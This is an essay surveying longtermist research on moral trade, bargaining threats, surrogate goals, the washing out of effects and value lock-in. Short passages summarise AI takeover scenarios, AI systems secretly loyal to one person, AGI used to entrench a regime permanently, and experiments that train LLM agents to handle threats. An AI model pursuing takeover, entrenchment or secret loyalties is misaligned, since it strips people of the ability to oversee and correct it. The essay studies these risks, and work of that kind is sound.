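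There is good reason to think the loss would be tiny, because the first civilisation can also expand at nearly full speed and turn to happiness only after it has reached the last available galaxies. Its probes would need an extra instruction, but they would already carry huge amounts of engineering and navigation data. If the instruction slows a probe by one part in a trillion, the probe falls behind by a hundredth of a light year over ten billion light years, which is far less than random delays would set it back.

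This works because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel, so the race ends before a tiny difference in speed can matter. In a universe with unlimited room, the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one. As the last galaxies fill up, civilisations also have less reason to burn whole solar systems for a little extra speed.

The argument assumes that the happy civilisation will postpone what it wants for billions of years and keep its goals intact throughout. Error-correcting codes should help by making digital instructions far more stable than genes. The argument also assumes that settled systems are easy to defend, because otherwise the competition would continue after the expansion stopped. If these assumptions hold, an even split with the fast spreaders is worth about half as much as having the universe to oneself, which is a much smaller loss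 than many people would fear.

### Paretotopia

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler (2024) argues more optimistically that growth can weaken the incentive to fight. He calls an outcome "Paretotopian" if almost everyone is better off than now and almost nobody is worse off. When resources are fixed, one side can gain only if another loses. But if total resources are about to grow a thousandfold, both sides can become vastly richer, and it matters much less who gets the bigger share.

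Suppose two countries each have half the world's resources, and each values resources logarithmically, so that every doubling is equally good. If the total grows 1,000-fold and they share it equally, each country's utility rises by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If one country instead seizes 90 per cent, its utility rises by about 7.5, which is only 0.6 more, and it risks a war.

The table shows the minimum chance of success that would make trying to grab 90 per cent better for a country than sharing equally, if a failed attempt leaves it with what it has now.

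| Growth in total resources | Logarithmic value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% |

Drexler is right that growth makes it unwise for countries with logarithmic preferences to try to grab a larger share. But a country with linear preferences never needs more than a five-in-nine chance of success to justify trying, however large the growth. A failed grab could also be much worse than the status quo, which strengthens his case for both kinds of country.

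The extra 0.6 is the same size however much the world grows. Drexler notes in a footnote that under a logarithmic formula, doubling a fortune is equally valuable at every level of wealth, whereas real people care much more about their first doubling than about doubling a windfall. His argument therefore depends on people judging the whole gain from their current position. A country that became rich in many small steps might find each step worth fighting over. Drexler also recognises that some people value power over others, which growth doesn't make less scarce.

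Paretotopia is an undemanding standard for the future because it measures improvement against the present. A world with 1,000 times today's resources could be better for every living person and still be worth almost nothing on the total view. Paretotopia would help bring about a near-best future mainly because people who aren't fighting have time to negotiate something better.

### Goods that everyone values a little

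The approaches so far try to satisfy different wishes, but another is to find something that everybody wants slightly. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, each of whom earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he values giving a coin away only a hundredth as much as keeping it.

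Now suppose each noble pays a one-coin tax. The peasants get 1,000 coins, and each noble thinks this is worth ten times what he paid. So every noble can refuse to give to charity and still vote for the tax. Poverty relief is a moral public good here, because many people want it to exist but none cares enough to pay for it alone.

Forethought applies this to space with an example in which a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill their galaxies either with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and doesn't value other people's simulations at all. Acting alone, they all choose simulations, and each person ends up with one galaxy they value. If they all switch to consensium, each person gets a million galaxies worth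 a thousandth as much to them, which is 1,000 times as much value in total.

This is much better than the twofold limit on hybrid goods between two groups, and it also works for linear preferences. When each person values their own project a thousand times as much as consensium, as in this example, it only requires more than a thousand people to cooperate. If fewer people than that hold power, consensium gets nothing. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and takes this as an argument for spreading power widely.

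But whether the deal succeeds depends on whose scale we use. Each person's ideal is a million galaxies of their own simulations, which would score 1,000,000. The deal raises them from a millionth of that to a thousandth, so by their own standards nobody gets close to most of what they want. On a moral view that values only consensium, though, the future goes from worthless to perfect. So if consensium really is best, mostly selfish people could create a near-best future without any of them becoming better people.

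People who cooperate may choose a bad goal. Forethought mentions two that people might share: punishing wrongdoers excessively, and keeping nature reserves that leave most of space empty. People may also cooperate in smaller groups. For example, a nationalist who values benefits to his country 100 times as much as consensium would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. Humans might also all prefer human-like minds, even if other minds could flourish more with the same resources.

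The other difficulty is free-riding. In Forethought's example, a person who keeps her galaxy for herself while everyone else switches scores about 1,001, slightly more than the 1,000 she gets by joining in. Everyone has the same incentive. A contract could take effect only if everyone signs, but then a single refusal voids it. If only 90 per cent must sign, each person can hope that enough others will. She might even alter her own mind to stop valuing consensium, so that nobody would ask her to contribute. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this and thinks the best answer is a government that can tax people, as in Christiano's kingdom.

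Tom Davidson's work on this problem, which MacAskill discussed with Wiblin, also includes a stranger solution called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It assumes that the universe, or a larger multiverse, contains enormous numbers of beings who make decisions much as you do. If you fund consensium, that is evidence that they do too, so your contribution is in effect matched many times over. If you free-ride, they probably do as well, so free-riding stops being attractive. The argument could persuade even a dictator, who has nobody on Earth to cooperate with. But it works only for people who accept the underlying decision theory, and Forethought's writers disagree about how large the effect would be.

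Forethought also found plausible preferences for which cooperation doesn't help. Many people now seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If they keep doing this, making consensium a million times cheaper won't change what they spend on it. That evidence comes from people who are poor by the standards of the future, but it is the only evidence about real behaviour in the argument.

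### Which compromise is best?

Even if people can bargain well, they need some idea of what a good compromise is. We might want a future that scores highly on average across moral views, or one whose lowest score on any view is as high as possible. Or we might want to make sure that the future doesn't score very badly on any view, and then maximise the average.

These can lead to different futures. Suppose three linear views have equal weight, and one values bliss, one wisdom and one the worship of a particular god. A hybrid of bliss and wisdom is worth 0.9 on each of the first two views and nothing on the third. The only decision is how to divide resources between the hybrid and worship.

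| Rule | Spent on the hybrid | Bliss | Wisdom | Worship | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Highest minimum | 53% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| No score below 0.2, then highest average | 80% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Nash bargaining, with a default of zero | 67% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The option with the highest average gives the worshippers nothing. The option with the highest minimum treats all three groups the same, but the result isn't mostly great on any of their views. Someone who thinks each view has a one-in-three chance of being correct, and wants the best chance of a near-best future, should choose the first row, though the worshippers would never agree to it.

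The averages also depend on treating the three scales as comparable. Ord doubts there is any sensible way to add up the gains from moral trade across views. The same problem arises for a single person who is unsure which view is right.

The minimum is weak in a different way, because one impossible demand can distort it. If a fourth group thinks any settlement of space is a disaster and rates every future in the table at zero, the rule can no longer distinguish between those futures. A rule with a floor has to exclude such a group or leave space unsettled. Somebody also has to choose the floor, and 0.2 has no special justification.

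Ord also points out that a trade can look worse to people who weren't part of it, or be worse on the correct moral view even if nobody holds that view. He thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits, since people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. This is a reasonable argument that trades will improve the world, but being near the truth may not be enough to reach a near-best future if the target is as narrow as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe.

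The rules lead to the same conclusion about groups that are easily satisfied. Suppose a fourth group joins the three in the table and wants only a common-sense utopia in one galaxy. Giving it that galaxy takes one part in 20 billion from everyone else. This raises the average, satisfies any floor, and barely affects the worst-off group. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend making sure that such groups get their small share, and it is hard to think of a moral view that would object, except one opposed to what they would do with the galaxy.

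## What can ruin a compromise

People who can bargain can also threaten each other. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't care about it at all. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he thinks are worthless. If Bob gives in, he loses the resources, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he would prefer that Alice had never existed. In the moral trades Ord describes, by contrast, both people think the deal makes the world better than if they had ignored each other.

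Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold some good that would cost her little to provide. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these threats, because she can usually get more leverage for the same money by threatening to do harm.

### What threats cost

Alice's threat to hurt animals can reduce Bob's share even if she never carries it out. Suppose they are dividing some resources, both value resources linearly, and both get nothing if the talks fail. Nash bargaining gives them half each. Now suppose Alice commits to causing suffering if the talks fail, and Bob thinks this suffering would be as bad as 40 per cent of the resources would be good. If all the resources are worth 1 to Bob, the value he gets without a deal falls from 0 to −0.4, and Alice's share rises to 70 per cent. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing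 to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to those who make them.

Threats that people carry out are worse. Suppose a share *t* of all resources goes to carrying out threats, people use everything else as well as possible, and a unit of bad counts *w* times as much as a unit of good. On a linear view the future is worth

1 − *t* − *wt*

The first loss is the good those resources could have done, and the second is the harm itself. If *t* is 1 per cent and bads weigh the same as goods, the future loses 2 percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the future is worth −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

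| Weight of bads | Value if 1% goes to threats | Share that brings the future down to 0.5 | Share that brings it down to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.5% | 1% |

The middle rows use the ends of MacAskill's range for how much more bads should count than goods. With those weights, a future that spends 1 per cent of its resources on threats is still near-best or only just short of it. The result is disastrous only if the weight is around 100 or if suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than happiness, which has the same effect in the formula. The table also assumes the worst possible threats, so cruder harms would reduce the future's value by less.

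Nobody has a good estimate of *t*. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that little has been published about them, partly because learning about them can make threats more likely. They conclude that preventing threats is worth a lot even if it takes many resources. If bads weigh 10 times as much as goods, using 5 per cent of all resources to stop threats that would have used 1 per cent leaves a future worth 0.95 instead of 0.89.

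Alice gains nothing by hurting the animals after Bob has refused, so he will only take her threat seriously if she has committed herself to it in advance. The unbreakable contracts that would help moral trade would also help her do that. But Bob may meanwhile have committed himself never to give in, and then she will carry out the threat. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes a similar accident between two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If each AI needs time to check what the other has done, both successors may be bound before either AI finds out.

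### Why a law might not be enough

Most legal systems ban extortion and blackmail, and most recognise duress, in which someone agrees to a contract because they have no reasonable alternative. But these laws usually apply only when the harm is serious. It is legal to ask a friend for money by telling her you will be sad without it, even if your sadness would distress her. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that no legal system yet rules out every threat that would destroy value, which suggests that it is hard to decide objectively where to draw the line.

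Threats can be hard to tell from trades because the same offer can be either. A farmer who offers to close his farm if an animal charity pays him is trading. Someone who opens a farm so that the charity will pay him to close it is extorting money. A court can distinguish them only if it knows what each would have done without the prospect of payment.

A court also needs a list of harms. If the list includes only what most people consider harmful, Alice can threaten things that only Bob minds. If it includes whatever any group considers terrible, a group that objects to all space settlement could forbid everyone else from leaving Earth. And people who expect to profit from threats have little reason to agree to the law.

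### Giving threats a harmless target

Another approach aims to make threats harmless instead of preventing them. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, says that Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, while working at the center. A blog post the following year named it "surrogate goals". In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and changes her own goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can then threaten to make the sphere instead, and if he carries out the threat, nobody dies.

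Humans can't easily change their goals like this, but they might be able to build AI delegates that have a surrogate goal from the start. If all threats shifted to harmless targets, the loss in the formula would fall from *t* + *wt* to *t*. With 1 per cent of resources spent on threats and bads weighing 100 times as much as goods, the future would be worth 0.99 instead of −0.01. Baumann says this doesn't stop extortion. Ideally the delegate gives in as often as before, so Bob still loses resources to Alice.

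Surrogate goals are hard to implement. The blackmailer has to believe that the new goal is real, but once an agent has the goal, it has a reason to keep it secret. The new threat should also be about as attractive to the blackmailer as the old one. If it is less attractive, he may ignore it or punish the agent for the change, and if it is more attractive, he will make more threats. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. Groups also have to coordinate, because if each member of a family adopts a different surrogate goal, a blackmailer may go back to threatening a life that they all care about.

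Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all better off whatever their original strategies were. Another is for two sides to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Each side still has to want the change, and may worry that the other will bargain harder if conflict would do less damage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which agents that can inspect each other's decision rules would each choose such an improvement. No agent then ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. But the proof assumes that agents commit simultaneously, can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect others to punish them for taking part.

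The first experiments on surrogate goals in AI systems appeared only in April 2026, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues. They wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens a language model's owner. Each has a normal version, such as a threat to spend $100 on adverts attacking the owner's business, and a surrogate version, such as a threat to burn $100. They wanted the model to give in equally often in both.

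Instructing the model to do this worked badly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, closely followed by a three-step procedure. The first prompt asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, the second asked it to translate that threat into the normal threat, and the third, which didn't mention surrogate goals, asked it to respond. This procedure also changed the model's behaviour least in other situations.

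That is encouraging, but the test was easy. The model could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious normal counterpart. The models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) are also now old. The experiments didn't test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless target, and the idea works only if it would. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably find safe Pareto improvements by themselves, but he worries that early commitments could rule them out. The field is also small, and for 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its budget.

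### Too few people at the table

A compromise can include the correct moral view only if somebody with power holds it. Suppose 1 person in 100 holds it, and the people in power are a random sample. The chance that at least one of them holds it is 1 per cent with one person in power, about 10 per cent with ten, 63 per cent with a hundred, and almost 100 per cent with a thousand. If only one person in a million holds the view, nearly 700,000 people would have to be in power for an even chance that one of them holds it.

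How much this matters depends on how much the holders of a view need. If one galaxy is enough for them, a single representative among a hundred equally powerful people could bargain for nearly everything they want. In that case, going from one ruler to a hundred raises the chance of a near-best future from about 1 per cent to 63 per cent.

If 1 per cent of people have the right values, then on a linear view with no hybrid goods, one randomly chosen ruler has the same expected value as a thousand. One ruler gives a 1 per cent chance that the right person controls everything, while a thousand give the right people about 1 per cent of everything. The single ruler therefore offers the better chance of a mostly-great future. This is a poor argument for dictatorship, because people who seize power aren't a random sample, and those most willing to do it are probably among the least likely to care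 about the good of others. The comparison still shows that concentrated power does the most damage to compromise where compromise would have worked best.

### What a majority can forbid

Even when many people share power, a majority can ban things it doesn't value but a minority values highly. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelics, which most rich countries have criminalised even though, to a hedonist, they are arguably the best goods money can buy.

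A simple majority vote does not account for how much people care. Suppose 60 voters would each lose 1 unit of value if the law allowed some activity, and 40 would each gain 50. The group bans it by 60 to 40, forgoing a net gain of 1,940 units. If the voters could make deals, the 40 could together give each of the 60 2 units and still keep 47 each.

People may also vote to show loyalty to their group, without thinking much about the question. A procedure that gives people what they want can also differ from one that combines their best guesses about what is right. If 1,001 people each have an independent 55 per cent chance of answering a moral question correctly, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But this holds only if they vote on the moral question rather than their own interests, and if they aren't all prone to the same mistake.

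Limiting what majorities can do also has a drawback, since a government needs broad powers to tax people for moral public goods or to ban cruelty used as leverage. The limits have to allow those laws and still protect harmless things that most people find strange or distasteful.

### Too late, or too early

Timing can change the result even if the voting rule and the people stay the same. In the earlier Nash bargaining example, an early deal gave the easygoing group and the utilitarians about 0.9 each. A later deal, made once the easygoing group was rich and its remaining wants had no limit, split the resources in half.

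Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives another reason to make some deals early, which is that they depend on people sharing the same uncertainty. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of ending up with all the world's resources after AGI. Both are easily satisfied, with value *x*/(*x* + 0.01) from a share *x*. If they gamble, each can expect about 0.5. If they agree beforehand to split everything equally, each gets 0.98. Afterwards the winner already has 0.99 and no selfish reason to share. (If both countries had linear values, each could expect 0.5 with or without the agreement, so this kind of deal also helps least where compromise is hardest.)

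The case against early deals is that they lock in the current balance of power before anyone has reflected much. Haste could also produce incompatible demands, as with the two AIs that each wanted 60 per cent. A sensible middle course might be to settle early on insurance and protection against threats, but leave open what each group does with its share.

### Which moral views a compromise could satisfy

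The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's verdicts on whether trade and compromise would lead to a mostly-great future, depending on which view is correct. The first column of verdicts assumes that a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats. ("Joint" views subtract bads from goods before applying the limit on value, and "separate" views do so afterwards.)

| Correct view | With threats carried out | Without |
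|---|---|---|
| Limited value, joint, bads count about as much as goods | Likely. The good left after subtracting the bad is still enough to get close to the limit. | Likely. A small share of the galaxies is enough to get close to the limit. |
| Limited value, joint, bads count much more | Unlikely. The harm cancels much or all of the good. | Likely. There is little harm to subtract, so a small share is still enough. |
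| Separate, with equal limits on good and bad | Unlikely. Goods reach their limit, bads reach theirs, and the total is about zero. | Likely. Goods reach their limit and bads stay far from theirs. |
| Separate, with little or no limit on bads | Unlikely. Harm keeps adding up after the good has stopped, so the future is probably worse than extinction. | Likely. Goods reach their limit and almost nothing counts against them. |
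| Linear, bads count about as much as goods | Probably not. Threats cost only a few points, but rival groups use most resources in ways this view considers nearly worthless. | Probably not. Preventing threats doesn't give this view's supporters more galaxies. |
| Linear, bads count much more | Unlikely. Its supporters own only part of the resources, and the harm outweighs much of what they achieve. | Probably not. Without the harm, they still own too little. |

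Both verdicts in the first row follow from the arithmetic, as do the "with threats" verdicts for the two separate views, as long as value has a low limit that applies to what humanity adds. With a higher limit, the amount of harm matters. If value reaches half its limit when humanity has 1 per cent of the good it could have, and half a per cent of resources goes to threats, even a separate view with equal weights gives a future worth about 66 per cent of the best.

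The "with threats" verdict in the second row depends on a guess about quantities. If threats take 1 per cent of resources and bads weigh 10 times as much as goods, the remaining good is still vast, so on a view with a low limit the future is almost as good as it can be. The verdict changes only if bads weigh more than 99 times as much as goods, and then the future is about as bad as it could have been good.

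The "likely" verdicts for separate views without threats are also judgements, and they seem optimistic. On those views, a civilisation that spreads to every star loses all its value if a millionth of what it creates is suffering, whatever the cause. So even if threats were prevented, every group would have to agree to remove nearly all the suffering it causes through carelessness or because it thinks some people deserve to suffer.

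The conclusions about linear views assume that few uses of resources are good on more than one of the rival linear views, and that supporters of the correct view will own well under half of all resources. Both assumptions are guesses. If either is wrong, a mostly-great future becomes much more likely on the linear view that treats goods and bads alike, even if people carry out a few threats.

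## Can present choices change the quality of the far future?

A fair compromise or a good constitution adds little to the value of the far future if its effects fade within a few centuries. Many people who care about the far future expect the effects of most actions to "wash out", meaning that after some date the actions make no predictable difference to how good things are. They consider extinction an exception because it is permanent. If they are right, people should work on survival rather than quality, however low *F* is.

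### Why effects might fade

Tarsney gives reasons to doubt that anyone can predict the far future. Expert forecasts in politics and economics are often barely better than chance, and they get worse over longer periods. In complex systems, tiny differences can become enormous over time. And few people are known to have correctly foreseen the effects of their actions centuries in advance.

He then gives four conditions for a lasting improvement. The new, better state has to matter, the action has to make that state more likely, and the state has to last. The old, worse state would also have had to last without the action. If a country would have adopted a reform 40 years later anyway, adopting it now gains only 40 years of benefit.

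Tarsney calls anything that erases the difference an "exogenous nullifying event". For survival, this could be a later catastrophe that kills everyone, or a new civilisation that would have filled the gap we left. If these events happen at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance that the difference still exists after *t* years is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. The expected value of the action is then

EV = *p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) *e*⁻ʳᵗ d*t*

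where *p* is how much the action raises the chance of the better state, *v*(*t*) is how much better that state is in year *t*, and the integral runs until the universe can no longer support life.

He uses this to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to reduce existential risk would raise the chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a figure he chose to be very pessimistic. The table gives the value of the second option as a multiple of the first.

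| Nullifying events | If we settle space | If we stay in the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| One per 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| One per 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| One per million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

The two options are equal when *r* is about 0.000135 (one event per 7,400 years) if we settle space, and about 0.000000012 (one per 83 million years) if we don't. In the space model, cutting *r* to a tenth can multiply the value by about 10,000, because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time.

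This weakens the case for work on quality. Tarsney suspects that *r* is higher for improvements to institutions and values than for survival, because they are easier to undo and more likely to happen later anyway. If *r* is one event per 1,000 years for a constitutional reform and one per 100,000 years for survival, and everything else is equal, the reform is worth about a hundred-millionth as much as survival. MacAskill and Trammell's factor of 100 for scale is too small to make up the difference.

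But Tarsney also shows that averages can mislead. Even if we give only one chance in a thousand to settling space, and one in a thousand to a rate as low as one event per million years, money spent on survival does at least 47 times as much good as money spent on public health. Nearly all the value comes from the unlikely case in which the effect hardly fades. The same reasoning should apply to quality. A typical reform may vanish within centuries, but the value of a particular reform depends mainly on the chance that it lasts. If that chance is minuscule, relying on it looks reckless, so defenders of work on quality need to show that it is reasonably large.

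### Not knowing which way an effect goes

We might also be confident that an effect will last but have no idea whether it is good, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Tarsney quotes an early version of this worry from G. E. Moore, who thought in 1903 that nobody reasoning sensibly about consequences would rely on forecasts beyond "a few centuries at most".

Some of this ignorance is harmless. If you hold a door open for a stranger, you may slightly change when their children are conceived, and so who exists in a thousand years. But this is as likely to produce a saint as a tyrant, so the possibilities cancel out.

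The problem is harder when there are serious reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Helping democracies build AI faster might stop autocracies from dominating the world, or it might feed an arms race. Suppose our evidence supports only a range of probabilities, from 40 to 60 per cent, that this help improves the future, and that the gain or loss would be 1 unit. The expected value is then anywhere from −0.2 to +0.2. If the stakes are a thousand times higher, the range becomes −200 to +200. So the vast size of the future, which usually supports longtermism, doesn't make it any clearer whether helping is better than not helping.

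If we pick the midpoint, 50 per cent, the expected value is zero, and a slightly different guess would reverse the decision. Tarsney's models assume that we can assign precise probabilities, and he expects that the case for longtermism may be harder to make without that assumption. The problem applies to survival as well as quality, because someone who has no idea whether humanity's future will be good also has no idea whether it is good for humanity to survive.

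Our evidence can also weaken gradually. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models an altruist who receives signals about the value of different actions, with more noise the further ahead she looks. In a simple model of this kind, if she expected no effect beforehand and the noise in an estimate is as large as the spread of the true values, she should expect half the effect the estimate suggests. If the noise is ten times as large, she should expect only about 1 per cent of it.

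### Is extinction really the exception?

In reply to the wash-out objection, MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) first questions whether extinction is so special. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would eventually build a technological civilisation, since Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If no other species did, he puts the chance of aliens eventually settling our part of the universe at about 50 per cent.

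On those figures, there is only about a 25 per cent chance that nobody replaces us. If the replacements would be as good as we are on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75 per cent less than if nobody would replace us. If they would create half as much value as we would, it is worth 37.5 per cent less. If they would create a third more, it is worth nothing. So even someone who works only on survival has to judge how good different civilisations would be.

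These estimates are very rough, and MacAskill notes that whatever killed all intelligent life on Earth might also make the planet much less habitable. The estimates don't make survival wash out in Tarsney's models. A 50 per cent chance of replacement over 500 million years is a rate of about 1.4 per billion years, well below both of his thresholds, though Tarsney thinks the true rate could easily be higher.

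MacAskill's second point concerns AI takeover, which many longtermists treat as a clear case where we can affect the far future. An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, so someone who thinks we can't predict which civilisations will be better has no longtermist reason to prevent a takeover, unless they make an exception for this comparison. If they can judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, MacAskill asks why they couldn't also judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

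One answer is that some comparisons are easier than others. A person can be sure that a garden is better than a car park without being able to rank two gardens. MacAskill replies that human futures also differ enormously in value, as he and Moorhouse argued. But large differences aren't necessarily predictable. His argument refutes the claim that we can affect only whether a civilisation exists, and never how good it is, but it doesn't show that we can judge the cases in between.

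### What it means to lock something in

MacAskill wants to identify effects that could have gone otherwise, will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the future to be. His term for such effects is persistent path-dependence. "Lock-in" is the more familiar term, but it suggests a state nobody can escape. It would therefore exclude a dictator who could give up power but never will, which is one of the cases people worry about most.

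He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. By this definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The world can keep changing after a lock-in. If one country comes to dominate the world, its government may change beyond recognition over the next million years, but the range of possible outcomes could be much narrower than before.

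Lock-in is a matter of degree. It can happen without anyone noticing, because it changes which futures remain likely.

### What could make values last

In the past, rulers died, children grew up with different values from their parents, and institutions drifted from their founders' aims. Inventions, disasters, rebellions and wars upset even careful plans. MacAskill argues that advanced technology could remove each of these causes of change. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

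AGI could run an institution whose goals don't drift. A world government that wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then give it control of a robotic police force and army. It could keep copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident would destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, officials could reload the original and ask whether the newer systems were still faithful to the constitution, as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he had meant. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if they could inspect each other's machines.

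This fails if the AGI never had the right goal, or if the original can't make sense of a world its makers didn't imagine. Madison, for example, would have to learn about satellites before he could rule on a case involving them. It also requires AI systems whose character is stable. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) uses "lock-in" for the point in an AI model's development at which its traits become hard to change. Its proposed tests include checking whether the model behaves the same way when someone rewords an instruction, and whether its core preferences survive further training. The paper's experiments suggest that when lock-in begins depends on the model's size and numerical precision, so a compressed copy might not be as faithful as the original.

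Lock-in could also happen because nobody is paying attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which AI-run media keep people focused on short, emotional crises. Institutions that plan ahead lose their staff and eventually their ability to plan, while AI systems keep allocating resources according to values that people wrote into them in 2026. This scenario is speculative, and a society with such a short attention span might also replace its AI systems impulsively, which could prevent those values from being locked in.

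Very long lives would remove another source of change. MacAskill asks us to imagine that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But people change their minds as they age, and copies with different jobs and experiences might come to disagree with one another.

People might modify themselves to make their faith or party loyalty impossible to shake, and others might do the same because of social pressure. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as wanting both to obey a particular teacher and to keep that desire. This matters for the long term only if these people stay in power. Someone whose beliefs can't respond to evidence will make mistakes, so they may lose power to more flexible rivals unless something else keeps them in charge.

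People could also design their successors. Most future beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and parents might be able to choose their children's values too. A dictator could keep power without secret police if every citizen was designed to love him. Values could also become fixed in a free society, if each generation made sure that the next one agreed with it. Moral progress might then stop, if it depends on younger people seeing things afresh. Values could still change if the design was imperfect, or if people decided to leave some of the next generation's values open.

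Other developments would make disruption less likely. At technological maturity, when people have invented nearly everything that is possible, no new weapon or machine can upset the existing order. Well before that, better forecasting could help rulers avoid blunders, epidemics and floods. But nobody knows how far away maturity is, and it would remove only one reason for change, since people could still argue about religion, for example.

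If one group dominated the world, it would have no foreign rivals to force it to change, though it could still split or fight over the succession. Its leader might also step down or reflect on his values, but MacAskill thinks this unlikely, partly because dictators don't have to listen to people who disagree with them. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post, lists several ways AI could help someone take over, including systems secretly loyal to one person. It describes this as a new threat that has received little empirical research.

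A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's forum post about the essay, argued that a single culture could never hold together across many star systems, because messages can't travel faster than light. This is a strong objection if staying in control depends on communication, but it is weaker against a government that sends a copy of the same AGI to every star, since the copies could enforce the same rules without waiting for orders.

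Finally, defence might become permanently easier than attack. An invader would have to cross many light years in plain view, and the defender could keep moving its resources or surround its star with dust, which is dangerous to hit at close to the speed of light. MacAskill thinks defenders would probably have the advantage, though he isn't confident. A lasting advantage would make "seizers keepers" permanent. But castles and trenches also gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways past them. Even if borders became permanent, ideas could still cross them and change what people believe.

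### From ten years to forever

Lock-in doesn't require all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can very probably stay in power for ten years and uses that time to make sure it can stay for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged.

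Whether a government can last forever depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. Suppose we divide its future into periods, the first about ten years long and each later one twice as long as the one before. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each period after that, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the government is certain to lose power eventually, but it still has a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 periods, or about ten million years.

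The point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent. MacAskill suggests, for example, that the American founders might have achieved a kind of lock-in if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds liberal values into the institutions that follow.

This example was chosen with hindsight from among many constitutions, and France's constitution of 1791 lasted only about a year. Most of MacAskill's evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves also shows how often they fail. Mary I burned Protestants to make England Catholic again, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. Hitler's supporters expected the Reich to last a thousand years, but it lasted 12, and Pol Pot's regime lasted less than four. The crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, did succeed, and the sect had disappeared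 from Europe by 1350.

MacAskill can reasonably reply that none of these rulers had an army of machines or any way to avoid death, but then no historical case tests the claim. We can learn from the long record of failure that lock-in is hard without such technology, but little about how hard it would be with it.

### How much might this century settle?

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than extinction or AI takeover. The variance wouldn't fall at all if an ideal forecaster could learn nothing about the long run from events before 2100, and it would fall to zero if those events fully determined the future's value.

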